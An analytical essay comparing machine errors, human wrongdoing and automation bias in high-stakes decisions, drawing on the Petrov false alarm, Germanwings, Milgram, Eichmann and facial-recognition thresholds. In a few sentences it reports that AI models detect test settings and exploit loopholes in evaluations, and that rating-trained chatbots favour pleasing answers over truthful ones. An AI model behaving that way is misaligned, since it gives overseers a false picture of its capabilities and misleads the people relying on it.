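# Machine Errors, Human Moral Failings and Automation Bias in High-Stakes Decisions

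## The question, the terms and how danger is compared

A high-stakes decision is one that is hard to reverse and can deprive a person of life, liberty, health or livelihood if it goes wrong. Judges make such decisions when they refuse bail, and doctors do when they rule out cancer. People once made all of these decisions, but automated systems now make some and advise people on many others. Harm can therefore come from a person who acts badly, a machine that gives a wrong output, or a person who accepts a machine's wrong output as correct. Psychologists call the tendency to trust automated advice too much automation bias. It is hard to determine which of these dangers is greatest, and under what conditions, partly because people usually frame the question in a way that compares unlike things.

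The best-known case of a person stopping a machine error happened in the early hours of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when a siren went off and a screen showed a missile launch from the United States. Reports of four more launches followed. Petrov later recalled, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), that the alert carried the "highest" level of reliability and that the protocol required him to go by the computer readouts. A group of radar operators had registered no missiles, but they counted only as a support service. He rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. When nothing had happened after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

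Petrov was suspicious partly because the alert looked so clean. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have done so under those conditions. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) add in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that he also thought nobody starts a war with just five missiles. They admit that their explanation of the fault is a guess. The satellite on watch was almost 32,000 km up, and near the autumn equinox it could line up with the sun and the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds there could then have reflected enough sunlight into the infrared sensors to imitate the hot gases of a missile's plume. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites a Soviet commission that reportedly came to a compatible finding, that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. In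 both accounts, the system misinterpreted real light.

The reverse case is the Germanwings crash of March 2015. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, found that the co-pilot waited until he was alone in the cockpit and then set the autopilot to fly the aeroplane into the ground. A rule already in force in the United States, which required a second crew member to stay with a lone pilot, might well have prevented this.

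### Four cases instead of two

A machine error is a wrong output from an automated system, whatever its cause and even if nobody is at fault. A human moral failing is harm that a person causes or allows and could be blamed for. Comparing the two means comparing how well machines perform with how well people behave. This leaves out people's honest mistakes. Counting those mistakes against people makes machines look better by comparison, so an advocate of either side can skew the result by choosing whether to include them.

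It also leaves out machine behaviour that would count as misconduct in a person. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI models now more often distinguish between test settings and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, which would be cheating if a student did it. The word "resembles" leaves open whether a model has anything like an intention to cheat.

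| Case | Example | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Honest human error | In 1977 a mistake during the loading of a nuclear-armed missile onto a Soviet submarine damaged the fuel tanks and led to a fire and an explosion (Podvig) | Nothing suggests that anyone intended harm |
| Human wrongdoing | The Germanwings co-pilot ordered the descent and kept the cockpit door locked (BEA) | He acted on purpose |
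| Machine error | Soviet software classed what was probably reflected sunlight as a missile attack (Forden and colleagues) | The output was wrong and no operator caused it |
| Machine behaviour that resembles wrongdoing | AI models exploit loopholes in the tests meant to assess them (Bengio and colleagues) | The same conduct in a person would be cheating |

Real events do not always fit a single category. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode during a demonstration for a visiting party official, without notifying his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff, and the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. Podvig rightly classes this as a procedural violation, but an observer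 at the General Staff who saw only the output would have called it a machine error.

The Germanwings crash is hard to classify for another reason. According to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), the captain left the cockpit and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He had practised the settings on the previous flight, so he clearly acted deliberately, but it is in doubt whether he was to blame. Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released* reports that private physicians knew of his severe mental illness but did not inform the aviation authorities because the guidelines on medical confidentiality were unclear, and that he kept quiet for fear of losing his licence. Anyone who thinks the illness removed his responsibility will take the case out of the wrongdoing row, but this does not change the amount of harm.

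The people who had to decide on the fixed rule did not find it an obvious remedy either. AINonline (2015) reported that Lufthansa, the airline's parent company, let a pilot remain alone in the cockpit, and that two days after the crash its chief executive saw no reason to change this. The company reversed its position the next day. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, recommended two people in the cockpit at all times, replaced this in 2016 with advice that each airline assess the risk and choose, and later reinstated the recommendation. Another fixed safeguard, the cockpit door built to resist intruders, had worked against the passengers by making it impossible to get in before the impact.

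### Who decides, and what can go wrong between person and machine

People and machines can divide a decision in three ways. A person alone decides without automated advice, as a magistrate does with a paper file. A machine alone decides and acts without a person reviewing the case first. A person advised by a machine makes the final decision but starts from the machine's output, as Petrov did.

Soviet planners in the 1980s discussed automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In this mode, often called the Dead Hand, a reserve command post would have issued the launch order automatically after confirming nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Podvig finds that the idea lacked high-level support and that the system never operated this way.

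A person's job title does not determine whether they decide with a machine's advice or the machine decides alone. A clerk who has forty seconds for each file and approves whatever the software proposes is officially an advised person, but in practice the software decides alone. European law still relies heavily on people deciding with a machine's advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It also obliges providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, but overseers who are aware of this bias can still have it.

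Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants and to neglect contrary evidence. A driver shows it when he follows the satnav down a road that a sign marks as closed. The two errors it produces have established names, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, adopts from research on human operators.

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Podvig recounts that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces, and one of them obeyed. Officers at that centre followed standard procedure, while those at the others recognised the mistake and departed from it. This was a commission error, but it is weak evidence of automation bias because soldiers also obey orders from people. An omission error is missing a problem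 because the automated system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked.

Overreliance is accepting machine output more often than is justified, for whatever reason. A lawyer who files a chatbot's case citations unchecked because the court closes in an hour is over-relying on it, even if she doesn't much trust it. Some researchers use the word much more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, also counts emotional dependence on AI systems and weakened social ties as overreliance, so a rating of "overreliance" in that sense covers far more than bad decisions.

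Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting machine advice that is correct or more accurate than one's own judgement. A nurse commits it when she overrides a dosing program with a better record than hers. Human-factors researchers also speak of disuse, which *Trusting the Tool* notes is often a result of false alarms. Petrov's telephone call shows how much these labels depend on the outcome. If the missiles had been real, which he thought as likely as not, he would have been rejecting a correct warning by making the same call. Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody can therefore achieve it in every case, but people can match their trust to the machine's actual reliability.

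### A measure of danger

One simple product puts people, machines and advised people on the same scale:

expected harm = number of decisions × failure rate × severity × share of failures not caught in time

The failure rate is the fraction of decisions that go wrong, through error or through wrongdoing. Severity is the average harm from a failure that nothing stops. The share not caught in time is the fraction of failures that no colleague, appeal or technical check intercepts before the harm occurs. The product does not include blame. This makes the comparison possible, but it also means the comparison cannot satisfy someone who thinks a deliberate wrong is worse than an accident with the same result.

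Suppose that a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year and that a wrong refusal costs the claimant €2,000. All the figures are invented.

| | Officials | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 2% |
| Failures | 500 | 200 |
| Share not caught in time | 20% | 80% |
| Failures that do harm | 100 | 160 |
| Expected harm | €200,000 | €320,000 |

The software fails less than half as often as the officials but does 60 per cent more harm, because the office's checks catch most of the officials' mistakes and few of the software's. The two would do equal harm if the checks caught half of the software's failures. The number of decisions can also change which does more harm. If the software is so cheap that the office runs every claim through it five times a year, there are 50,000 decisions and the expected harm is €1.6 million. Where software only replaces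 officials, both columns should have the same number of decisions, because a larger total that comes from extra decisions doesn't show that the software is more dangerous.

The advised arrangement fits into the same scheme, with the person as one of the checks. Take a yes-or-no decision in which the machine is wrong with probability *e*, the person accepts wrong advice with probability *a*, and the person rejects right advice with probability *r*. Together they fail at the rate

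*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Automation bias raises *a* and algorithm aversion raises *r*. If an official using the software above (*e* = 2%) catches one wrong recommendation in five (*a* = 80%) but overturns one right recommendation in a hundred (*r* = 1%), the joint failure rate is about 2.6 per cent. That is lower than the rate for the officials alone but higher than the rate for the software alone, so adding a person does not necessarily make a machine safer, even when the person catches some of its errors.

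Multiplying the average severity of failures by the average share that go uncaught gives the correct average harm only if the two are unrelated. If half of all failures would cost €1,000 but are always caught in time, and the other half would cost €3,000 and are never caught, the averages are €2,000 and 50 per cent. Their product is €1,000 of harm per failure, but the true figure is €1,500. This calculation tends to understate deliberate harm, because a person who intends harm can choose a moment when nobody is able to intervene. The product is also an average over time. Correlated errors, which occur together because they share a cause, can make the worst year far worse without changing that average.

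Organisations usually know the number of decisions because they keep records of them. Failure rates can be measured wherever the right answer eventually becomes known, and most experiments on people and machines measure only this term. But a rate measured in a test may not hold in real use, especially for AI models that can tell the difference between the two. Estimates of the rate of deliberate human harm are close to guesswork because people conceal their intentions. In the Germanwings case, the BEA found that nobody had told the employer or the authorities about the co-pilot's condition, and that the pilots who flew with him had reported no concerns.

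Assessing severity takes both counting and judgement. Deaths and lost income can be counted after the event, but figures for newer harms are sparse. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but say there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Expert panels fill such gaps with estimates, and a commenter quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asks how much cognitive bias there is in proposing a shift of "a round number like 5-10%".

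The share of failures not caught in time is usually the weakest of the four figures, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Accounts of the Petrov case disagree about this figure. In the popular version, his call was the last check before a nuclear war, and Petrov himself told the BBC he had known that nobody would be able to correct his mistake if he made one. Podvig argues that the alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, that the higher centres would probably have recognised it as false, and that Soviet procedure in any case was to wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before launching. At most, he says, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to be transmitted but does not give one. Chatham House, the London policy institute, credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to that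 command. The two accounts therefore agree on the next step but differ on how likely it was. Podvig's is more detailed, and in it Petrov is one check among several, though Podvig concedes that the Soviet record is fragmentary.

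## How people who believe they are acting rationally do serious harm

Many people who do serious harm hide very little, unlike the Germanwings co-pilot, who hid his plan because anyone who knew of it would have stopped him. They have concluded that the act is right, or at least part of the job, and they will explain it to anyone who asks. A person's own conscience is usually the earliest check on a harmful decision, before any colleague or court of appeal, but it doesn't stop people who see nothing wrong with what they are doing.

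### Switching off self-condemnation

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) sought to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can do terrible things without giving up those standards. In his account, people refrain from cruelty largely because they expect to condemn themselves for it. That expectation restrains them only while it is active, and Bandura described eight ways people turn it off, which he called moral disengagement.

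| Mechanism | What the person does | Illustration from Bandura |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | Soldiers come to see killing as a way to preserve peace |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a harmless name | Dead civilians become "collateral damage" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | Terrorists point to the cruelties that their own people suffer |
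| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to an authority | Nazi prison commandants claimed that they were only carrying out orders |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over many people | A guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners said he was not the executioner |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids, plays down or disputes the damage | An arms dealer did not want to know what his customers did with the weapons |
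| Dehumanisation | Denies the victims human qualities | Greek torturers called their victims "worms" |
| Attribution of blame | Treats the victim or the circumstances as the cause | One side in a conflict picks out a defensive act by the other and calls it the provocation |

The change is usually gradual. The guard in the table took part in 126 executions, earning an extra $35 for each, and joked that this was a lot of money for "baby-sitting". At first he thought about the executions when he got home, but by the end they were just another job to him.

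Bandura and two colleagues tested two of these mechanisms in a 1975 experiment. Participants acted as supervisors and chose the strength of electric shocks to punish a group of problem-solvers for poor work. No one actually received a shock. Some supervisors chose alone and others as a group, and the experimenters described the problem-solvers in humane, neutral or animal-like terms. Supervisors gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility or had heard the animal-like description, and much stronger shocks when both applied. Because the experimenters set these conditions beforehand, it is reasonable to conclude that the conditions caused the difference. Supervisors who excused their behaviour also punished more harshly, but this is weaker evidence that excuses lead to harm, because they may have punished first and found the excuse afterwards. An excuse found afterwards can only make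 the next act easier. Many of Bandura's historical examples have the same problem, since they come from what people said after the harm was done.

His account fits organisations especially well. He argues that disengagement is easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor see anyone suffer from it. An official who forwards a list of suspected benefit cheats to the payments department is in that position, and someone who hands the task to a machine may be similarly removed from the harm. Seeing the victim makes disengagement harder. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson intervened against American soldiers during the My Lai massacre after he saw a terrified woman with a baby in her arms.

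### When the moral question drops out of sight

People who disengage in Bandura's sense have often recognised a moral question and set it aside. *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes people who hardly notice the moral question. A manager sees a decision as a matter of cost or engineering and handles it competently on those terms. She acts in her own interest and sincerely believes that she has kept to her principles. Tenbrunsel and Messick name four things that help her do so: euphemisms, gradual steps, mistakes about what caused what, and the limits of her own perspective. They expect ethics training that ignores these to achieve little, which is plausible because a manager who has learned how to answer ethical questions must still recognise when she faces one.

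A rule meant to improve conduct can make it worse. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) found in two studies that people cooperated less under weak penalties than under none. The second study suggested that the penalty led participants to see a business decision where they would otherwise have seen an ethical one. *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) later showed that the frame itself affects how far people misrepresent the facts. Changing how participants thought about the decision, for instance how much they were concerned for others, could increase or reduce the misrepresentation.

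*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) describes a test in which people act as investment advisers and choose among four funds using nine years of returns. Most recommend the one with excellent returns and almost no volatility. No honest fund could have such a record for so long, and the figures come from a fund that fed money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Advisers who recommended it lost 90 per cent of their clients' money in the following period.

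Rees and colleagues use a trader's recollections to argue that such advisers did wrong without knowing it, but his words don't fit that theory well. He said that he and his coworkers knew the gains were statistically impossible, and that "You'd stop yourself from wondering." To stop himself from wondering, he must have noticed something was wrong, so his clients could fairly blame him. His was a human moral failing, whereas an adviser who never saw the problem may have made an honest mistake.

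Experiments do not settle how often people are really unaware that they are acting wrongly. Negotiators misrepresented their information more when they could win $100 than when they could win $1, but deliberate liars would do the same. A study by Kern and Chugh (2009), discussed by Rees and colleagues, provides better evidence. Negotiators who faced a loss lied more and sought more inside information than those who faced a gain, but only under time pressure. If the lies had been a deliberate strategy, more time should not have removed the difference. Rees and colleagues also argue that people predict they will behave well, do what they want when the moment comes, and later remember their behaviour as better than it was. If so, asking professionals about their own conduct will miss much of the harm.

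### Reasoning towards a conclusion already wanted

Even a person who recognizes a moral question and thinks hard about it can reason badly. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argue that self-interest works automatically and often unconsciously, while understanding one's duties to others often takes thought. For example, a doctor who owns a share in a scanning clinic might find the case for a scan strong before she has considered whether the patient needs one. On this account, more thought should help her, but she will be relying on estimates that her interest has already biased.

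People who believe they are acting rationally can easily justify serious harm as serving the greater good. Bandura notes that anyone who defends violence as the lesser evil has to judge both that peaceful means would fail and that the violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. Both judgements are forecasts, and people who prefer a violent option tend to judge the threat as more serious. Superficial details can also influence these forecasts. In an experiment by Gilovich (1981), people were asked how the United States should respond to a threat against a small country. They favoured intervention more when the description recalled Munich than when it recalled Vietnam, although the resemblance had no bearing on whether intervention would work.

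Moore (2016) reports in *Always the hero to ourselves* that people's feelings about themselves influenced whether they recognised a recorded voice as their own. Recognising a voice is very different from deciding bail, but the finding suggests that a motive can alter what a person takes to be a plain observation, which people feel no need to justify.

### Harm as a duty

Some people do harm because they believe it is their moral duty. In *Evil* (1997), the social psychologist Roy Baumeister traced cruelty to four causes: material gain, wounded pride, idealism and pleasure in hurting. He found idealism the most disturbing, because idealists mean to do good and see their opponents as obstacles to it. The regimes that killed the most people in the twentieth century believed they were building a better society.

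Fiske and Rai (2014), in *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, go much further. In their theory, the perpetrator hurts or kills to make a relationship what he thinks it must be, as when a father beats a disobedient son or a family kills a daughter for the sake of its honour. They hold that most violence has such a motive, though they judge most of it to be immoral. In *The prevailing wisdom*, Fiske and Rai (2014) add that the motive need not be purely moral, because people usually have several conflicting motives at once. This makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute, since a robber who feels that society owes him something has a moral motive of a sort, and perpetrators have good reason to describe their motives as moral.

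Unlike Bandura's theory, in which conscience restrains violence of every kind and dehumanizing victims should make all of it easier, this theory holds that conscience drives some violence, and that the perpetrator then needs a human victim who can understand and deserve the punishment. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) tested this in five experiments. It found that dehumanizing victims increased violence done for some other end, such as shooting a man to take his money, but did not increase violence driven by conscience. In Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, the researchers explain that moral violence arises only when perpetrators see their victims as able to think and feel. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) successfully replicated the work as part of a project on online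 experiments. Because people cannot commit violence in an online experiment, the finding concerns what they say they would do or accept.

Evidence from atrocities is thin on both sides. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes a lack of data linking dehumanisation to mass killing, although writers on genocide often cite the link. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Bandura's own list begins with moral justification, and he says that a high purpose makes people approve of themselves for acts they would otherwise condemn. They mainly still disagree about whether reminding people who do harm of the victim's humanity would hold them back. It probably would help with a claims manager who wants to save money, but might do little with one who thinks the claimants deserve to suffer.

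### Milgram's experiments and what they measured

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began the best-known experiments on harmful obedience in 1961. For the first, reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited forty men from around New Haven for a supposed study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher". The "learner", an accomplice, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts, although the learner received no shocks. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in turn, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

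Twenty-six of the forty men, or 65 per cent, went to 450 volts. Milgram had described the procedure to psychiatrists, who expected about one person in a thousand to go that far. He then varied the set-up and collected the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

| Condition | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, with audible protests | 62.5% |
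| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to force the learner's hand onto the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 20% |
| An apparent volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0% |
| Another person presses the switches and the participant does a side task | 92.5% |

The famous 65 per cent is therefore one result among many. Bandura complains that people rarely mention that most participants refused once they had to hurt the man directly and watch him suffer. The last row is the most worrying for high-stakes work, because few people in a large organisation carry out the harmful act themselves, and almost everyone in Milgram's study was willing to help somebody else give the shocks.

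For ethical reasons, later researchers could not repeat the full procedure. In *Replicating Milgram*, Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. In the version Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants went past this point, and 26 of those 33 continued to 450 volts. Burger found that 28 of 40, or 70 per cent, were ready to continue past 150 volts, despite being told several times that they could leave and keep their money. This figure is not comparable with Milgram's 65 per cent, which counts people who reached 450 volts, three times as far up the scale. If the same proportion as in Milgram's study had continued to the end, about 55 per cent of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, but nobody has shown that they would. Burger also excluded volunteers whom the experiment might distress, and nobody knows how they would have acted.

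Milgram explained obedience by proposing that people who enter a hierarchy can slip into an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible for the result. This describes the participants who sweated and protested but carried on. It explains less well why obedience ranged from none of the participants to nearly all of them across different versions of the study, when every version was a psychology experiment.

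In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and with science, which they thought a worthy cause, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. They cite the experimenter's set phrases as part of their evidence. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to a shared purpose, whereas "You have no other choice" is a plain order, and in Burger's study everyone who heard the order refused. But the order came last, so only the most reluctant participants heard it, which could explain why they all refused. To address this, Haslam, Reicher and Birney gave each participant only one kind of phrase, in a milder task, and the order was again the least effective (*Nothing by Mere Authority*, 2014).

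If Milgram was right, harm comes from people who have stopped judging, and an organisation can reduce it by holding each of them responsible for the outcome. On Haslam and Reicher's view, these people have decided that the work justifies the harm to someone else, and they will gladly accept responsibility for it. Bandura takes a position between the two. He points out that a functionary who disowned all responsibility would work only while someone watched him, and that the most effective functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors and none to the people they harm. His account seems to fit the evidence best, because it explains both the diligence and the excuses.

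Critics have also questioned whether Milgram measured obedience at all. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants could tell from the experimenter's calm that nobody was in real danger. Just over half of Milgram's participants later said they had fully believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry, a psychologist and writer who listened to the recordings for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people to continue far more than four times. In a reanalysis, Perry and colleagues (2020) found that participants who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. If they are right, the headline figures overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. The differences between conditions would still hold, unless moving the learner closer also changed how many people believed in the shocks,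 which it may well have done. Some conditions also had only 20 participants.

### Eichmann: thoughtless or convinced?

A similar dispute runs through the history of the Holocaust. Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and an Israeli court tried him in 1961. He claimed to have lived by Kant's moral philosophy. The philosopher Hannah Arendt attended part of the trial, and in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described a man who spoke in clichés, cared about his career and could not see anything from another person's point of view. Arendt called this thoughtlessness, by which she did not mean stupidity. Eichmann could plan railway transports across a continent but, in her view, never stopped to consider what they were for.

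The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth disputes this portrait in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011). She studied the notes Eichmann wrote while hiding in Argentina and the conversations that Willem Sassen, a former SS man, recorded with him there in 1957. Among friends, Eichmann boasted of his work and regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews. He had also thought about that work a good deal and had a worldview to justify it. In Stangneth's reading, he played the dull official at his trial because he had a better chance of saving his life as a minor functionary than as a committed Nazi.

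Her evidence about Eichmann himself is stronger. Arendt saw only a small part of the Argentine material, and what Eichmann said to sympathisers before his capture deserves more trust than his defence in court, even allowing for some boasting. Arendt's idea can still hold without Eichmann as its example. A person may hold an ideology passionately without ever examining it, and some office workers certainly process harmful files without thinking. But Eichmann is the wrong example to use to show that people can do monstrous harm without conviction. Bandura likewise cites the historian Daniel Goldhagen, who documented that many perpetrators of the German genocide were more than willing.

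Arendt and Stangneth attribute harm by people who believe they are rational to different failures. Arendt describes an official who reasons well about means but does not consider the end they serve. Stangneth describes an Eichmann who also reasons about the end, but from false and hateful premises. The more consistently he reasons from them, the more dangerous he becomes, so asking such a man to stop and think will not help much.

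### Yudkowsky's argument for rules

People who cannot tell when their own reasons are bad may need to distrust those reasons. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, suggests that humans evolved to believe they were seizing power for the good of the tribe while in fact serving themselves. He calls this "corrupted hardware". People do not notice the bias because its conclusion simply looks true to them. That a harmful act seems right is therefore weak evidence that it is right, and people do better with a flat rule such as "do not murder, even for the good of the tribe". He leaves the word "seems" out of the rule because people would otherwise answer that, in their case, the act really is beneficial.

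The essay contains no figures, but a made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose people consider doing serious harm in 100,000 cases, and it is justified in 1 case in 1,000. The harm looks justified in all of those justified cases and in 5 per cent of the others.

| | Truly justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Cases that look justified | 100 | 4,995 | 5,095 |

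Harm is justified in only 100 of the 5,095 cases where these people feel sure that it is, so they are wrong about 49 times out of 50. They judge well by ordinary standards, recognising every real case and rejecting 95 per cent of the false ones. They are still wrong this often because real cases are very rare.

Suppose every act kills one person, but justified acts save five people each and unjustified acts save nobody. If people act whenever killing looks justified, their justified acts save a net 400 lives, while their unjustified acts kill 4,995 people. A rule against all such killing would give up the net 400 lives saved but prevent the 4,995 deaths.

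Philosophers often test moral rules with a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander in front of it. Yudkowsky imagines replying that a human being can never be as certain as the story requires. He then calls this reply a dodge, and he is right, because people do sometimes face such choices. As he points out, every legal system already reflects some decision about how many innocent people to jail in order to catch the guilty.

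That concession leads to the main objection, that rigid rules also do harm. In the example, 400 people die because of the ban, and Petrov was right to break a protocol that required him to go by the computer. Yudkowsky answers that the rule only has to do better than case-by-case judgement across all cases. He defends it by its consequences and does not think it sacred. A reader commenting on the 2012 rerun of the essay applies the same point to groups, arguing that a tribe that forbids cheating outright will do better than one that allows it whenever it benefits the tribe.

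Whether this answer succeeds depends equally on how often people wrongly think serious harm is justified and how often it actually is. If harm looked justified in only 0.4 per cent of the cases where it wasn't, a ban would prevent about as many deaths as it caused. If people misjudged fewer cases than that, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. If serious harm were justified in 1 case in 20, about half of the cases that looked justified would be, and a ban would do far more damage than it prevented. Surgeons, for example, regularly have good reasons to cut people open. The argument therefore supports flat rules against acts that are hardly ever justified and that tempt the person deciding, such as falsifying evidence against a suspect they believe is guilty. It gives little support to rigid procedure in general. Petrov disobeyed an instruction to trust a machine, not a ban on killing,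 and disobeying was the more cautious course.

The bias itself also needs more evidence than an evolutionary story. The negotiation research that Rees and colleagues review partly supports it, since powerful negotiators bluff and lie more often than weak ones. In that research, people also allocate money more selfishly as their power over another person grows, but the trend reverses when the other person is completely powerless. Power's tendency to corrupt therefore seems to depend on the situation, and no one has measured a figure to replace the invented 5 per cent.

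Yudkowsky exempts artificial minds from the rule if their estimates are well calibrated. He argues that corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation, which would not arise by itself in a well-designed AI. The exemption is weaker than it sounds because fallible people build these systems, and developers now train them on text in which people justify all sorts of things. More importantly, the arithmetic does not depend on the cause of the false alarms. Even without any desire for power, a machine that wrongly classed 5 per cent of unjustified cases as justified would also be wrong about 49 out of every 50 cases it classed as justified.

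### How often it happens

None of this evidence gives a failure rate for the measure of danger. Milgram's 65 per cent is the share of volunteers who obeyed in a situation he designed to make refusal difficult, and the table above shows how much that share changed when he altered the setting. Historians study Eichmann because of the scale of what he did, so his case cannot show what share of officials would have done the same. A usable rate would require a sample of ordinary bail rulings or treatment decisions and a way to identify which of the harmful ones a person could be blamed for, and people who have deceived themselves cannot supply that information. Even behaviour that researchers can observe directly is hard to measure. Rees and colleagues cite estimates that negotiators use deception anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent of the time, and most of those lies do not lead to anyone losing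 their life or liberty.

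## How automated decision makers fail

Machine failures are easier to trace than failures of conscience, because ordinary decision software has no motives to hide and an investigator can usually recover its inputs and outputs. A program that decides benefit claims, for instance, reads records about the claimant, calculates a score for the outcome its designers chose to predict, compares the score with a cut-off, and sends the result to an office that pays or refuses. A fault in any one of these steps can be enough to cause a wrong refusal.

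### From input to action

The records may be wrong before the program reads them. US states now check their voter rolls with SAVE, a federal tool that looks up people's citizenship in government databases. An election official in Boone County, Missouri, found that the second person on her list of supposed noncitizens was a man her staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony. The Texas Tribune reports that more than half of the voters flagged in the county turned out to be citizens. One cause is outdated Social Security data. The fact-checking site PolitiFact says the Social Security Administration has relied on new citizens to report the change in person, so someone who never did can still be listed as a foreigner. The agency that runs SAVE says it checks for inconsistencies by hand before it sends results to the states, but any such check of Boone County's results missed many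 errors.

The SAVE tool flags very few people, 0.015 per cent of registered voters in Texas according to the think tank CBPP. But NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) notes that noncitizens who vote are also extremely rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber real finds. The tool also runs so many searches that a small shift in its reported accuracy meant thousands of citizens wrongly flagged, according to a calculation by The Washington Times (2026).

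A program with perfect records can still predict the wrong thing. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they choose a target they can measure and hope the two go together. Chatbot developers, for example, want accurate answers, but they train their models partly on people's ratings of answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) cites 2024 research which found that people tend to prefer answers that match their expectations over accurate ones. A model that learns from such ratings may get better at pleasing people but become less truthful when the truth is unwelcome.

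Models can fail when a case is unlike anything in their training data. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. One multiple-choice question depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling about job protection. Only one model answered it correctly, while random guessing among the four options would have produced three or four correct answers. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being newer than the training data. That explanation fits the older models better, because several of the others came out a year or more after the ruling and may have learned too little about it. In either case, most of the models chose a wrong answer with no warning to the user.

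It is also hard to predict which cases an automated system will get wrong. Bengio and colleagues call the performance of leading systems "jagged" because these systems can answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture. An employer can usually trust a person who has done the hard part of a job to do the easy part, but can't assume the same of a model.

Software can also fail because of its threshold, the score at which its output changes from no to yes. UK police forces run around 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how alike two faces are and returns the photographs that score above the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more real ones. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition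 technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

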